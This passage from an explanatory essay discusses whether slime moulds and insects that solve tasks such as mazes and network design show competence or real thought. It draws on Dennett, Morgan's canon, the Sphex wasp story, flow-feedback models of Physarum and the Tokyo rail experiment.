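# Competence without rational thought: how researchers reacted when bees and slime moulds solved complex tasks

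## Why simple organisms were expected to fail

*Physarum polycephalum* is a yellow slime mould that lives on damp, rotting wood as a single giant cell with no brain or nerves. In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki's group in Japan reported that a specimen that had spread through a small maze withdrew from the dead ends and left one thick tube along the shortest route between two pieces of food.

Over the next two decades, other groups reported honeybees that passed tests of sameness and number, and bumblebees that pulled strings to reach sugar water. Many researchers had not expected this. People solve such tasks by thinking, or feel that they do, so it was easy to assume that any creature that solved them must think too. Either these organisms think more than most biologists had supposed, or the tasks need less thought than they seem to. Arguments over which is true tend to go wrong early because the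 word "intelligent" has several meanings.

### Competence, comprehension, concepts and deliberation

Competence here means reliable success at a kind of task, whatever produces the success. A thermostat is competent at keeping a room at 20 degrees. Comprehension means understanding what one is doing and why it works, and it shows when one can apply that understanding beyond the task at hand. A baker may make a good loaf every week just by following a recipe exactly, but will also know what to do in a cold kitchen if they understand that yeast makes the gas that lifts the dough.

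A concept is a representation of a category or relation that its owner can apply to new cases that look different from the old ones. A child who has learned to pair socks and then pairs playing cards without further teaching has some concept of sameness. Another child might pair the same socks equally well without that concept, having learned only which particular socks go together. Deliberation is comparing possible actions in thought before acting. A commuter deliberates when he hears that his train is cancelled and compares taking the bus with cycling before he leaves the house.

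Competence and rational thought often occur separately in ordinary life. A fast typist may be unable to say which letter is to the left of G, while a beginner at chess can deliberate for ten minutes and then lose the queen. An animal's success at a task therefore shows competence, but any further claim, such as that the animal reasoned, needs separate evidence.

### Dennett's "competence without comprehension"

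The philosopher Daniel Dennett summed up the gap between competence and understanding as "competence without comprehension". His paper *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009) begins with Robert Beverley MacKenzie, a hostile critic of Darwin. In 1868 MacKenzie complained that on Darwin's theory a perfect and beautiful machine could come into being although "it is not requisite to know how to make it". Dennett thought this an excellent summary of the theory and saw nothing wrong with what it described. Natural selection produces highly refined eyes and wings, and no step of the process involves any understanding of them.

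Dennett found the same idea in Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. "Computer" was then a job title, and many computers were women with mathematics degrees. Turing broke their work down into steps so small that none required a knowledge of arithmetic. Dennett's 2012 essay for The Atlantic, *'A Perfect and Beautiful Machine'*, gives the example of a clerk who may have trouble telling a row of eleven nines from a row of ten. The comparison can be split into many simpler acts of discrimination, so that no person or machine has to take in the whole number. A machine that performs those acts in the right order does arithmetic correctly without understanding what arithmetic is. Dennett (2018), in *Comment on Schliesser*, still drew the parallel, describing Darwin's inversion and Turing's as "a pair of sibling species".

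In the Atlantic essay, Dennett says schooling explains why people found both ideas offensive. Parents send their children to school, and frown on rote learning, because they expect competence to come from comprehension. He grants that this is almost always the right approach for human beings, but thinks it is a mistake to treat it as a law about competence in general.

Dennett's animal example is the cuckoo chick, which pushes its host's eggs out of the nest. An observer can easily see that fewer mouths mean more food for the chick, but the chick benefits without understanding this. Dennett calls this a "free-floating rationale", a good reason, not represented in any mind, for a behaviour or body part. Similarly, the caddis fly larva builds a sieve that strains food out of running water. The sieve has much the same design features as a lobster trap, for much the same reasons, but the larva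 doesn't understand those reasons, whereas lobster fishermen can explain most of the features of their traps.

The cuckoo's egg-pushing is easier to explain than the bee's string-pulling, because selection had a very long time to shape it, whereas no bee's ancestor ever met a string tied to an artificial flower. If a bee that pulls the string is competent without comprehending, something within its own lifetime must have supplied the competence, and an appeal to evolution leaves open what that was.

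People who borrow Dennett's slogan often leave out the second half of his view, that competence and comprehension are not separate. He writes that a computer's processor "sorta" understands addition, in the minimal sense that it reliably adds when required to. A chess program sorta understands that its queen is in danger, and a small child sorta understands the sentence "Daddy is a doctor". Enough of these partial competences together deserve to be called comprehension, though there is no principled line where it starts. The 2009 paper adds that as a competence grows, it becomes less persuasive to insist that it contains no comprehension at all.

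Dennett knew that many philosophers disagree and hold that one either understands a thing or does not. He names John Searle and Roger Penrose among those who deny that any series of mindless steps could add up to a mind. If understanding is all or nothing, the question "does the bee understand what it is doing?" has a yes-or-no answer. If Dennett is right, it is better to ask how far the bee's understanding extends, and to which new situations. Experimenters can investigate that with more tests, whatever they think understanding is. People now have the same dispute about language models.

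### Three meanings of "rational"

The word "rational" causes a similar problem. Blaisdell's encyclopedia entry on animal cognition, *Rationality* (2018), gives two definitions. The first is reasoning by logic, and a computer can qualify because the definition doesn't require any particular physical mechanism. The second is behaving optimally, which researchers judge by comparing what an animal does with a model of the best it could do.

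The zoologist Alex Kacelnik had already distinguished three senses of the word in his 2006 chapter "Meanings of Rationality". He observed that philosophers and psychologists usually mean that a belief or action came about through sound reasoning. Economists mean consistent choice, however the preferences arose. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, for example, should prefer tea to water. Biologists mean behaviour that serves an animal's fitness (roughly, the success of its genes in later generations) in the conditions under which the behaviour evolved.

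Kacelnik's own work with starlings shows how an animal can have the third without the first. In an experiment that he published in 2001 with Luis Bautista and Joost Tinbergen, captive starlings could earn food by walking or by flying. Flying is faster and costs far more energy. There are two obvious ways to say which is better. One is the net rate of gain,

(energy gained − energy spent) ÷ time,

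and the other is efficiency, energy gained ÷ energy spent. With invented numbers, suppose that a meal is worth 100 units. Walking costs 20 units and takes 20 seconds; flying costs 40 and takes 10. The net rate is then 4 units a second on foot and 6 on the wing, so a bird that maximises rate should fly. Efficiency is 5 on foot and 2.5 on the wing, so a bird that maximises efficiency should walk. The starlings' real choices fitted the net rate much better.

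For a small bird that must feed itself within a short day, a high rate of net gain is a plausible proxy for fitness. The result is no evidence that starlings calculate this rate, because a bird that simply came to favour whichever option had yielded more per minute would make the same choices.

The second and third senses also differ. Kacelnik, Cynthia Schuck-Paim and Lorena Pompilio argued that obeying the economists' axioms is neither necessary nor sufficient for behaviour to be biologically adaptive. Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among Inconsistent Rationalities?*, highlighted an example from Kacelnik and his colleagues, in which animals sensibly try actions that bring in less energy in the short term. Such an animal may be learning which patch to visit the next day, even though its choices look like mistakes if only short-term energy is counted.

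"The slime mould behaved rationally" may be true in the biologist's sense but false in the philosopher's, and readers cannot tell from a headline which sense the writer means.

### Morgan's canon and associative learning

In an 1894 textbook, the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan set out a rule that psychologists still call Morgan's canon. It says that one should not credit an animal with a higher mental process if a lower one can account for what it did. His favourite illustration was his own fox terrier, Tony, which could open the garden gate by putting its head through the railings and lifting the latch. Morgan had watched the dog put its head out between the bars in one place after another until it lifted the latch by accident, and then waste less and less time on the wrong gaps over some weeks. A visitor who had not seen this would have concluded that the dog understood latches.

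Tony used associative learning, which means learning that one event or action goes with another. In one standard form, the animal links two events, as Pavlov's dogs linked a signal with food. In the other, which Tony used, it links an action with a result. Bees are very good at linking events. A hungry honeybee sticks out its tongue when sugar water touches its antennae. If an experimenter puffs a scent at the bee just before the sugar, the bee learns to stick out its tongue for the scent alone after a few pairings, sometimes after one. Researchers can explain this without assuming that the bee reasons about scents.

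Most deflationary explanations, which attribute an impressive result to a simpler process than the one first credited, appeal to associations, and they have a good record. But Morgan's canon sets the burden of proof and isn't evidence about what happened inside any particular animal. With enough ingenuity, one can explain almost any behaviour by association after the fact, so someone who applied the canon strictly might never credit an animal with a concept even if it had one. Morgan saw this danger and added in a later edition that the canon does not rule out a higher process where there is independent evidence for it. Much of the skill in later bee experiments went into getting such evidence, usually by testing the bees on things they had never seen in training.

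Dennett describes the field as a long contest between "romantics", who credit animals with more comprehension than they need or have, and "killjoys", who credit them with less. The killjoys' account was unusually plausible for insects.

### The wasp that repeats itself

A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* stocks her burrow with paralysed crickets for her young to eat. She drags a cricket to the entrance, leaves it there, goes inside as if to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported in 1879 that when he moved the cricket a few inches away while the wasp was inside, she dragged it back to the entrance and went in alone again. He repeated this forty times with one wasp, and she did the same thing each time.

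The story reached philosophy through *The Machinery of the Brain* (1963), in which Dean Wooldridge, an engineer and co-founder of an aerospace company, retold it without naming Fabre. He compared the wasp's behaviour to a set of computer subroutines. Dennett quoted the passage in 1973 and returned to it for thirty years. Douglas Hofstadter quoted it in his Scientific American column in 1982 and coined "sphexish" for behaviour that looks thoughtful but is mechanical. In *Elbow Room* (1984), Dennett used the word to describe a fear about free will, that people may be sphexish too, only less obviously. By then the wasp had become a standard example. One later author wrote that an experimenter could catch out every *Sphex* wasp this way, and another likened the wasp to a calculator.

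In *The Sphex story*, the philosopher Fred Keijzer (2013) went back to the original accounts and found that they already contained contrary evidence. Fabre had repeated the experiment on a second colony, some distance from the first, where the wasps gave up the inspection after a few rounds and dragged the cricket straight in. He called these wasps a clever minority but did not say how he knew that they were the minority. He firmly opposed Darwin and believed that God had fixed each species' instincts. Wooldridge left out an American wasp that stopped repeating herself, although his probable source, a popular 1931 work by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, describes her in the same paragraph as the forty-times story.

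The American wasp belonged to George and Elizabeth Peckham, and Lloyd Morgan, of the canon, was among the first to pass their result on. Keijzer also followed the test through the later literature:

| Who ran the test | Wasp | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | *Sphex flavipennis* | Forty repeats by one wasp; in another colony, some broke off after two or three |
| The Peckhams, 1900 | *Sphex ichneumonea*, one wasp | Broke off after four repeats on two days, after seven on a third |
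| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to twenty repeats, then broke off |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | Three or four repeats at most |
| Brockmann, 1985 | *Sphex ichneumoneus*, 31 wasps | Twelve made all fifteen repeats, ten broke off, nine gave up or did not finish |

Jane Brockmann's experiment is by far the most careful of these. She set the prey down at fifteen positions around the entrance, at four distances between 2 and 8 centimetres, in random order, and finished with the spot the wasp herself had chosen. Her results partly support Fabre, since more than half of the 22 wasps that either completed the series or broke out of it completed it. In *More Hunting Wasps*, Fabre reports the same test on a wasp of another genus, *Tachytes*, which kept going down alone however often he moved her locust. Rigid wasps exist and may even be common, but the record rules out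 the claim that every wasp behaves this way, which the philosophers' argument depended on.

The wasp's repeated inspection of its nest may not be stupid either. Walter Teschner pointed out that some wasps use the trip inside to turn round, so that they come out head first, ready to grab the prey. To skip the inspection, they would have to learn a new manoeuvre at the entrance. Brockmann thought that turning round also guards against prey getting stuck in the tunnel. Gerard Baerends found that *Ammophila* wasps keep several nests at once, inspect each, and adjust how many caterpillars they bring according to what they found, sometimes a day later. This behaviour doesn't fit well with the picture of wasps as mechanical, but it never became a popular example among philosophers.

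Keijzer offers two guesses about why the bad version of the *Sphex* story lasted. The first is that it suits both sides of an old quarrel. Fabre could use it to show that insects lack real minds, and Wooldridge and Dennett could use it to show that mechanism can pass for mind, even in humans. A 2007 article gives this guess some support, since it mentions the doubts about *Sphex* in a footnote but keeps the example because the general idea was clear enough. The second guess, which Keijzer allows is more speculative, is that the story startles readers because a creature that seemed to be acting for itself turns out to be under the experimenter's complete control.

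Anyone who had learned about insects from this literature would have expected a bee to do well at the tasks it faces in nature and to fail when a scientist changed them. The experiments with bees and slime moulds tested how these organisms handled unfamiliar tasks.

### The bee and the slime mould

A honeybee's brain has about a million neurons in roughly a cubic millimetre, compared with some 86 billion in a human brain. Around a third of the bee's neurons are in the mushroom bodies, a pair of structures that combine signals about smell, sight and reward. A summer worker lives for about six weeks and spends the last two or three foraging. She learns the colour, scent and position of rewarding flowers, and remembers her way home over several kilometres. Karl von Frisch showed before the First World War that bees can learn to link a colour with sugar, and later that they signal the direction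 and distance of food by dancing. The usual view was therefore that bees combined elaborate instincts with an ability to learn associations quickly.

Bees are also convenient to study. A forager that finds a dish of sugar water fills up, flies home, unloads and returns within minutes, and repeats this all day. An experimenter can therefore mark a free-flying bee with a dab of paint on its back and give it dozens of trials. Bumblebees, which were used in the string and ball experiments, have brains with the same basic structure and live in colonies small enough to keep in a laboratory box.

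*Physarum* has none of this equipment. Biologists classify it as an amoeba rather than an animal or, despite the name "slime mould", a mould. In its feeding stage it is a single cell with a vast number of nuclei in a shared body of fluid, and it can spread over many centimetres. A network of tubes runs through it. The tube walls squeeze rhythmically and push the fluid back and forth, reversing its direction every minute or so. This pumping moves nutrients around the cell and lets it creep forward at around a centimetre an hour. It grows towards food (oat flakes, in laboratories) and away from bright light and salt. If it is cut in two, both pieces live, and they can fuse if they meet again. Textbooks explain associative learning as a change at the junctions between neurons. *Physarum* has no neurons, so an explanation of its behaviour has to start with the tubes.

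## Slime moulds finding short routes: the maze and the Tokyo rail map

Nakagaki published the maze experiment with Hiroyasu Yamada and Ágota Tóth as a short paper in Nature, *Intelligence: Maze-solving by an amoeboid organism* (2000). They laid walls of dry plastic film, which *Physarum* avoids, on a sheet of damp agar jelly and put pieces of the mould in the passages. The pieces spread and fused into a single organism that filled the maze, including its dead ends. The researchers then put food at the two exits.

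The mould was already in every passage of the maze when the food was added, and it then withdrew from some of them. The word "maze" can mislead here, because it suggests a rat that starts at the entrance and has to find its way. BBC News got this order wrong in *When slime is not so thick* (2000), which said that the prospect of food at the end had enticed the mould through the maze.

The path between the exits split in two and rejoined twice, giving four possible routes. *Formation and Optimisation of Vein Networks in Physarum*, a master's thesis by de Almeida (2023), gives the segment lengths, to within a millimetre, as 41 mm and 33 mm at one split and 44 mm and 45 mm at the other. After four hours, the dead ends were empty and one tube remained. In every trial it ran through the 33 mm segment, which de Almeida puts at about 22% shorter than the alternative (the rounded lengths give 20%).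 The mould's choices split about evenly between the 44 mm and 45 mm segments, whose 2% difference in length is smaller than the variation caused by the tube wandering within its passage.

The four routes through the maze measured 77, 78, 85 and 86 mm, excluding the stretches they all shared. The mould always ended up on the 77 or 78 mm route, whereas most accounts say it found the shortest route every time.

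### Early reactions

In the Nature paper, the three authors wrote that "cellular materials can show a primitive intelligence". BBC News quoted the sentence and said that some of the lowliest creatures might not be as primitive as people had thought. RIKEN (2000), the research institute where Nakagaki worked, announced a world first in a Japanese press release. It said the result was surprising because scientists had assumed that a lump of protoplasm without nerves could not do advanced information processing.

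RIKEN also classed the maze as a hard problem in combinatorial optimisation, like working out the best order for a salesman to visit his customers. The maze is much easier. The salesman's problem soon becomes unmanageable as the number of customers grows, but computers have had fast methods for finding the shortest route between two points since the 1950s, and satnavs do it on maps with millions of junctions.

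NPR (2000) reported that slime mould experts considered the maze result "far from remarkable". They may have had in mind that people who keep *Physarum* often see it withdraw from bare ground and thicken the strands between food sources. Chemists also had reason not to be surprised, because Tóth had co-written a 1995 paper in Science in which waves in a chemical reaction traced the shortest path through a labyrinth. In *Morphogenesis of tube network in true slime mold*, Nakagaki and Yamada noted that the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, a chemical mixture in which waves spread spontaneously, may also navigate a maze, and they proposed treating the mould as a thin sheet of reacting chemicals.

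### How flow selects a tube

The team first suggested, in *Path finding by tube morphogenesis in an amoeboid organism* (2001), that interactions between the rhythmically pulsing parts of the cell might account for the result. In *A mathematical model for adaptive transport network in path finding by true slime mold* (2007), Tero, Kobayashi and Nakagaki left out most of the rhythm and got the same result from a model based mainly on flow through tubes.

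The model is based on two rules of thumb from the earlier experiments. A tube with no food at its open end tends to disappear, and when several tubes connect the same two pieces of food, the longer ones tend to disappear. In the model, both rules follow from feedback between the flow through a tube and its width.

Most of the organism gathers on the food, and its contractions there squeeze fluid into the tubes. At any moment one food site pushes fluid out and the other takes it in, so the model has a source and a sink with a fixed total flow between them. (In the real mould the flow keeps reversing, but when the three authors put this into the simulation, the results were essentially the same.)

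The fluid divides among the tubes as water does among pipes. For each tube,

flow = D × pressure difference ÷ L,

where L is the tube's length and D is its conductance, a measure of how easily fluid passes through a tube of that width. Conductance rises with the fourth power of the radius, so a tube twice as wide has a conductance sixteen times as large.

Each tube then changes according to its own flow:

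rate of change of D = f(flow) − D.

The term f(flow) is the widening that flow causes, and −D is the shrinkage that goes on all the time. In the simplest version, linear reinforcement, f(flow) equals the flow. A tube therefore widens when its flow is greater than its conductance and narrows when its flow is less. A wider tube carries more flow, which widens it further. Since the total flow is fixed, the other tubes then carry less.

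Dead ends disappear first because fluid can't flow steadily into a passage with no way out. Without flow, a tube's conductance shrinks exponentially. In the simulations, the dead ends had gone by time 5, where one unit is how long an unused tube takes to lose about 63% of its conductance.

Two tubes that join the same pieces of food take longer to sort out. Suppose that one is 2 units long and the other 1, that both start with a conductance of 0.5, and that the total flow is 1. The same pressure difference acts on both tubes, so the flows are in proportion to D ÷ L, which is 0.25 for the long tube and 0.5 for the short one. The long tube gets 1/3 of the flow and the short tube gets 2/3. The long tube's conductance therefore changes at a rate of 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, and the short tube's at 2/3 − 1/2 = +1/6. A moment later the short tube has the advantage of width as well as length, so its share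 of the flow is now above 2/3. Solving the equations for this case gives:

| Time | Conductance of short tube | Conductance of long tube | Ratio, short to long | Share of flow in long tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.653 | 0.347 | 1.9 | 21% |
| 2 | 0.772 | 0.228 | 3.4 | 13% |
| 5 | 0.944 | 0.056 | 17 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 209 | 0.2% |

The tubes can't reach a steady state in which both carry flow. A tube keeps a constant width only when its flow equals its conductance, which by the flow formula requires the pressure difference to equal the tube's length. Both tubes have the same pressure difference, so it can't equal both lengths, 1 and 2. In this example it starts at 4/3 and falls towards 1, which is always too low to maintain the long tube.

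Each tube's width depends on the flow through it, and the tubes affect one another only because they share one supply of fluid. No part of the mould therefore needs to measure a length or compare two routes.

The physical cause of the widening is less certain. Tero, Kobayashi and Nakagaki suggested that the fluid, which can move at a millimetre a second, drags on the tube wall and aligns its fibres. They did not know exactly how the cell's material produces the feedback.

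### How far the model can be trusted

The shorter tube always wins only if reinforcement is linear, meaning that the widening is directly proportional to the flow. The three researchers also tried versions in which the widening is proportional to the flow raised to some other power. With powers above 1, the network settled faster, but a long tube could win if it started wide enough. If the widening goes with the square of the flow, the long tube in the example wins when it starts with more than four times the short tube's conductance. Because conductance increases with the fourth power of width, the long tube needs to be only about 41% wider to reach that threshold. With powers below 1, both tubes survived whatever their starting widths.

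Nobody had measurements precise enough to determine the power. The researchers thought a curve that levels off was the most realistic, since real tubes have a maximum width. With such a curve, several routes can persist when the total flow is strong. Real moulds similarly keep more routes when there is little food to cover, because more of the body is left over for connections.

The team also tested living mould on a ring with arms of 42 and 13 mm, and it kept the short arm. This supports the general idea of feedback. But with such unequal arms, the square-law version would normally keep the short arm too, so the experiment does little to show which version the mould follows.

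De Almeida's thesis raises the more basic objection that the 2007 model does not conserve fluid. The flow formula applies to an incompressible fluid, so the total volume in the tubes should stay constant, but in the two-tube example more than half of it vanishes. De Almeida built a version that conserves volume and found that its final network depended heavily on the starting state of the tubes. In a maze with equally long routes, the route that began with the best tubes survived.

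A real mould has somewhere to put the spare fluid, because most of its body moves onto the food. The objection therefore weakens the equations more than the idea behind them, and de Almeida keeps the feedback between flow and tube width because it agrees with what experimenters have seen.

### A proof for every maze

The two-tube calculation doesn't show what happens in a maze with hundreds of junctions. In *Physarum Can Compute Shortest Paths* (2012), Bonifaci, Mehlhorn and Varma proved that linear reinforcement finds the shortest route in any network. Earlier proofs had covered only special shapes. According to *A revised model of fluid transport optimization in Physarum polycephalum* (2016), Tero, Kobayashi and Nakagaki had covered the ring, and Miyaji and Ohnishi a ring with one cross-link between its arms.

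Even one cross-link makes the problem much harder. In a plain ring, fluid always runs from source to sink along both arms, so one can track the ratio of their conductances, as in the table. The flow in a cross-link may reverse as the surrounding tubes widen and narrow, and there is no single ratio to track.

Bonifaci and his colleagues instead looked for a quantity that falls continuously until the network has settled. Its main part resembles a construction cost. It is the sum of each tube's length times its conductance, divided by the capacity of the network's tightest bottleneck. In the two-tube example, this is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 at the start, and it falls steadily to 1, the length of the shorter route. They say they found the formula by analysing parallel tubes, running many simulations and guessing.

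The theorem holds for any starting state in which every tube has some width. All the flow ends up on the shortest route, or on the shortest routes if several are equally short. So tubes that respond only to their own flow can solve a maze of any size, which Nakagaki could not have shown by testing a few mazes.

But the theorem is about the equations in the biologists' model, which Bonifaci and colleagues took as given. They left open whether other response curves, including the one that levels off, would also work. They describe the experimental mould as retreating to the shortest path every time, which leaves out that it chose the 44 mm and 45 mm routes about equally often. They also call *Physarum* a natural computer that evolution developed over millions of years.

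### The Tokyo rail map

In the next experiment the mould had to join many points instead of two. This is a much harder problem for a computer, because new junctions can go anywhere and no known fast method always finds the shortest network. The convergence proof did not cover this problem.

For *Rules for Biologically Inspired Adaptive Network Design* (2010), Tero, Takagi and colleagues made a flat arena 17 cm wide, with an edge that followed the Pacific coast around Tokyo. They put food at 36 sites representing Tokyo and the surrounding cities, and a small piece of mould at Tokyo. The mould spread outwards in a continuous sheet, covering one city after another, and the sheet thinned into tubes behind its advancing edge. After 26 hours, a network joined the cities. In some runs, the researchers shone light on the areas representing mountains, lakes and sea. The mould avoided those areas,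 and its networks then looked more like Tokyo's rail network.

The team compared the mould's networks with the real one on three measures. Cost was the total length of all the links, and efficiency was the average distance between two cities along the network. The team expressed both relative to the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of direct links that joins all the cities. Because this tree has no loops, travellers have to make detours and any broken link cuts off part of the network. The third measure, fault tolerance, was the chance that a single broken link would do this.

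| Measure | Minimum spanning tree | Tokyo railway | *Physarum* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total length | 1 | About 1.8 | 1.75 ± 0.30 |
| Average distance between cities | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 ± 0.04 |
| Single breaks that cut something off | All | 4% | 14% ± 4% with light; 20% ± 13% without |

The slime mould's network very closely matches the Tokyo railway on cost and efficiency, but it is less fault-tolerant. "Rules for Biologically Inspired Adaptive Network Design" describes the railway's advantage as marginal, yet by the paper's figures a random break is three to five times as likely to isolate part of the mould's network as part of the railway.

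The slime mould networks matched the railway's total length only on average, and their lengths varied a good deal across the 21 networks. The researchers report that repeated experiments gave a range of solutions, many of which resembled the railway. Two networks can also match on all three summary figures even if their links run between different towns.

Placing the food where the cities are partly explains why the network resembles Tokyo's, since neighbouring towns along a coast will usually end up joined in any sensible network. But that placement doesn't guarantee a good score on all three measures. When the team tried a simpler method, adding extra links to the minimum spanning tree, journeys became shorter but fault tolerance was poor.

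The researchers extended the 2007 model to many food sites. At each step the computer picks one site at random as the source and another as the sink, and the tubes adapt as before, with a response that levels off as flow increases. The simulated network closely resembled Tokyo's under one choice of settings. Under another, it had more fault tolerance relative to its total length than either the railway or the mould, scoring 0.7 against about 0.5 for each of them.

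### How the Tokyo story changed in the telling

Popular accounts often turned "comparable" into "the same" or "better". GOOD, in *How a brainless slime mold recreated the Tokyo rail system*, said the mould had found the same paths that teams of engineers took years to plan. Science News, in *Slime mold is master network engineer*, joked that the engineers "could have just asked a slime mold". Tero, Takagi and colleagues, however, had begun their paper by saying that most transport networks have emerged without any clear overall design and remain tied to the priorities of their early days. If so, the mould matched a network built piecemeal, which is less surprising than outdoing a master plan.

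The claim that the mould did better has some basis, but not much. Its networks were slightly shorter on average than the railway, 1.75 against 1.8, but the difference means little given a spread of 0.30. The computer model clearly improved on the railway, but only after the researchers had adjusted its settings. In a commentary in Science, Wolfgang Marwan praised the model for producing networks as good as or better than real ones, as Science Codex reported in *Slime design mimics Tokyo's rail system*. Metropolis Japan, in *What Slime Mold Revealed About Tokyo's Railway System*, instead credited the mould, which could supposedly "in some cases improve upon" the railway. Even SwarmLab, a group that works with slime moulds, headed its account in *#SlimeLapseGallery* (2015) "Outsmarting engineers since 2010".

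The headline of Foodbeast's *How Japan Used Oats And Mold To Make Its Subway System More Efficient* departs furthest from the study. The team did not change the railway or try to. Yet the same article quotes Mark Fricker, one of the Oxford authors, as saying that the mould has no central brain "or indeed any awareness of the overall problem". *Slime mould attacks simulates Tokyo rail network* (Yong, 2010), which appeared a day before the paper's publication date, was broadly accurate in saying that the mould had no plan in mind and that its tubes looked a lot like the railway.

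Nagurney (2010), a specialist in transport networks, had a different complaint, that the paper cites no literature from before 1996, although researchers had been working on network design for decades. The omission matters because the paper compared the mould's networks only with one real railway and a few simple geometric networks, and not with the best network that a planner's optimisation software could find for the same 36 points. Matching Tokyo's railway is a weaker result than matching that network would be, because the railway's builders also had to deal with mountains, landowners and existing lines.

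### The cheapest arrangement of tubes

Tero's model describes how a tube network changes, but it doesn't explain why the end state should be a good one. Solé and Pla-Mauri tried to explain this with an argument from energy in *Cognition as least action*, a November 2025 preprint that the Journal of the Royal Society Interface published in 2026.

They counted two costs. Friction takes energy out of the fluid as it moves, and it takes less in wide tubes. But the organism also has to maintain its tubes, and a wide or long tube needs more upkeep. For two tubes that join the same points, with a total flow of 1 and a suitable choice of units, the combined cost is

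1 ÷ (D₁/L₁ + D₂/L₂) + (L₁D₁ + L₂D₂).

The first term is friction and the second is upkeep. In the earlier example, with lengths 1 and 2 and both conductances at 0.5, friction is 1.33 and upkeep is 1.5, for a total of 2.83. If only the short tube remains, with a conductance of 1, the total is 1 + 1 = 2. If only the long tube remains, the total is 2 + 2 = 4. No arrangement has a lower total than the short tube alone, so a process that keeps lowering the total will end there.

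The phrase "least action" comes from physics, where many laws can be stated as some quantity taking its smallest possible value. Solé and Pla-Mauri limit the principle to how fluid divides among the tubes at a given moment. The slow changes in tube width follow a separate downhill process, from which they recover Tero's rule only with suitable assumptions about upkeep and how quickly tubes respond. Their account is therefore mostly a new way of understanding the 2007 model, and it shares the uncertainty about whether real tubes follow that model.

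It can still be tested. In *Slime Mold 'Intelligence' Might Just Be Physics After All*, Öz (2026) points out a prediction for a ring with arms of equal length. Many ways of dividing the flow between the arms are then equally efficient, so the final division should depend on the tubes' starting widths. An experimenter could vary those widths and check whether the final division changes.

Solé and Pla-Mauri also discuss a mould that spread from a single piece of food along two branches, which met and closed a loop. The whole network then retracted and disappeared. In the model, a loop with only one food site has no source and sink, so nothing drives a flow around it and the tubes decay. This could explain the retreat, which an onlooker might put down to the mould surveying the area and judging it barren. But a starving mould might abandon a place for other reasons too.

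### Water, marbles and chemical waves

If saving energy is enough to find a short route, living things should not be the only ones to do it. Solé and Pla-Mauri list several non-living systems that also find efficient paths:

- Water seeping through soil or another porous material mostly follows the paths of least resistance.
- Chemical waves spread through every passage of a maze. If they move at the same speed everywhere, the first wave to reach the exit has come by the shortest route.
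- Some droplets move along a chemical gradient, which can lead them through a maze to the source of the chemical.
- Marbles rolling on a tilted surface settle together into arrangements of low energy that resemble efficient transport networks.

A chemical wave finds the route by arriving first and leaves the passages unchanged, while the mould reshapes its own body to form the route. Of the four, seeping water seems most similar to the mould, since it also divides among channels according to their resistance. If the water also wore its channels wider, it would have a version of the mould's feedback. In all these examples, no part of the system has information about the whole maze.

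### Was anything solved?

Solé and Pla-Mauri conclude that the mould's apparent intelligence emerges from physics in an artificial setting and is not "an intrinsic cognitive faculty". The experimenters built the maze, chose where to put the food and recognised the remaining tube as a solution. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl finishes at the lowest point, but nobody says that it solved a problem. On this view, "maze-solving" is a figure of speech that is useful if it isn't taken literally.

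The opposite answer is that every ability has a mechanism, so explaining an achievement physically doesn't make it less of an achievement. Breaking arithmetic into mindless steps, as Turing did, doesn't make the sums any less correct. If a neuroscientist fully explained how a person finds the way home, that person would still have found it.

The people who worked out the mould's mechanism saw no conflict between a physical explanation and intelligence. Tero, Kobayashi and Nakagaki explained the behaviour in terms of flow and tube width, and in the same paper they wrote of the organism's smartness. *Threshold sensing yields optimal path formation in Physarum polycephalum* (2025) models the mould as a kind of electrical circuit. Like Solé and Pla-Mauri's work, it finds that simple physical rules lead to the best path, but it presents this as support for the idea that simple living things compute.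 In *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) go further. They define intelligence as the efficient search of a space of possible solutions, and they count following an energy gradient as one way living things search. On that definition, the energy account describes how the mould is intelligent and gives no reason to deny its intelligence.

Much of this dispute is about the word "solve". The mould and chemical waves both solve mazes if solving means reliably reaching the right answer to a kind of problem, but not if it also requires having the problem in mind. Anyone who finds it absurd to credit a chemical wave could reasonably require that the solver build and maintain its own machinery and benefit from the result. The mould might meet that condition. It uses resources to build and maintain its living tubes, and short, thick tubes let it keep most of its body on the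 food while remaining a single organism, whereas water gains nothing by draining quickly. The mould's behaviour may therefore well be rational in the biologist's sense. Natural selection plausibly favoured the feedback for this reason, but neither the maze nor the Tokyo experiment tested that.

The mechanism weakens the case for deliberation. The mould did not need to compare routes in advance, because it was already in every passage and the routes competed physically for fluid. If feedback between flow and tube width is enough to produce the result, success in the maze is not evidence of deliberation. Lloyd Morgan's rule about his terrier applies especially strongly here, because equations describe the simpler process and, at least for the linear version, there is a proof that it works.

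This reasoning applies only to the tasks that the models cover. The models start from a network that already spans the maze, and they leave out how a mould explores new ground or finds food. They also don't explain the experiments in which moulds appear to learn, which are central to the dispute over whether an organism without neurons can have cognition.

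## Slime moulds that anticipate, remember and choose

Biologists first brought *Physarum* into the laboratory to study how it moves. At the time, "no one thought it could make choices or behave in seemingly intelligent ways", the slime mould researcher Chris Reid says in Scientific American's *How Brainless Slime Molds Redefine Intelligence*. After the maze experiment, researchers began to borrow tests designed for animals with brains to find out whether events hours or days earlier changed what a mould did next, and whether its choices followed a consistent rule.

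### Slowing down for a dry spell that never came

*Physarum* crawls more slowly when the air turns cool and dry. In *Amoebae Anticipate Periodic Events* (2008), Saigusa, Tero and colleagues used this to test whether it can pick up a rhythm. They let a piece of mould crawl along a lane half a centimetre wide, in air at 26 °C and 90% humidity, and measured the position of its tip every ten minutes. After a few hours they made the air cooler and drier (23 °C and 60%) for ten minutes. They did this three times at equal intervals, usually an hour, and the mould slowed each time. They then kept the air warm and damp, but many moulds still slowed when a fourth dry spell was due.

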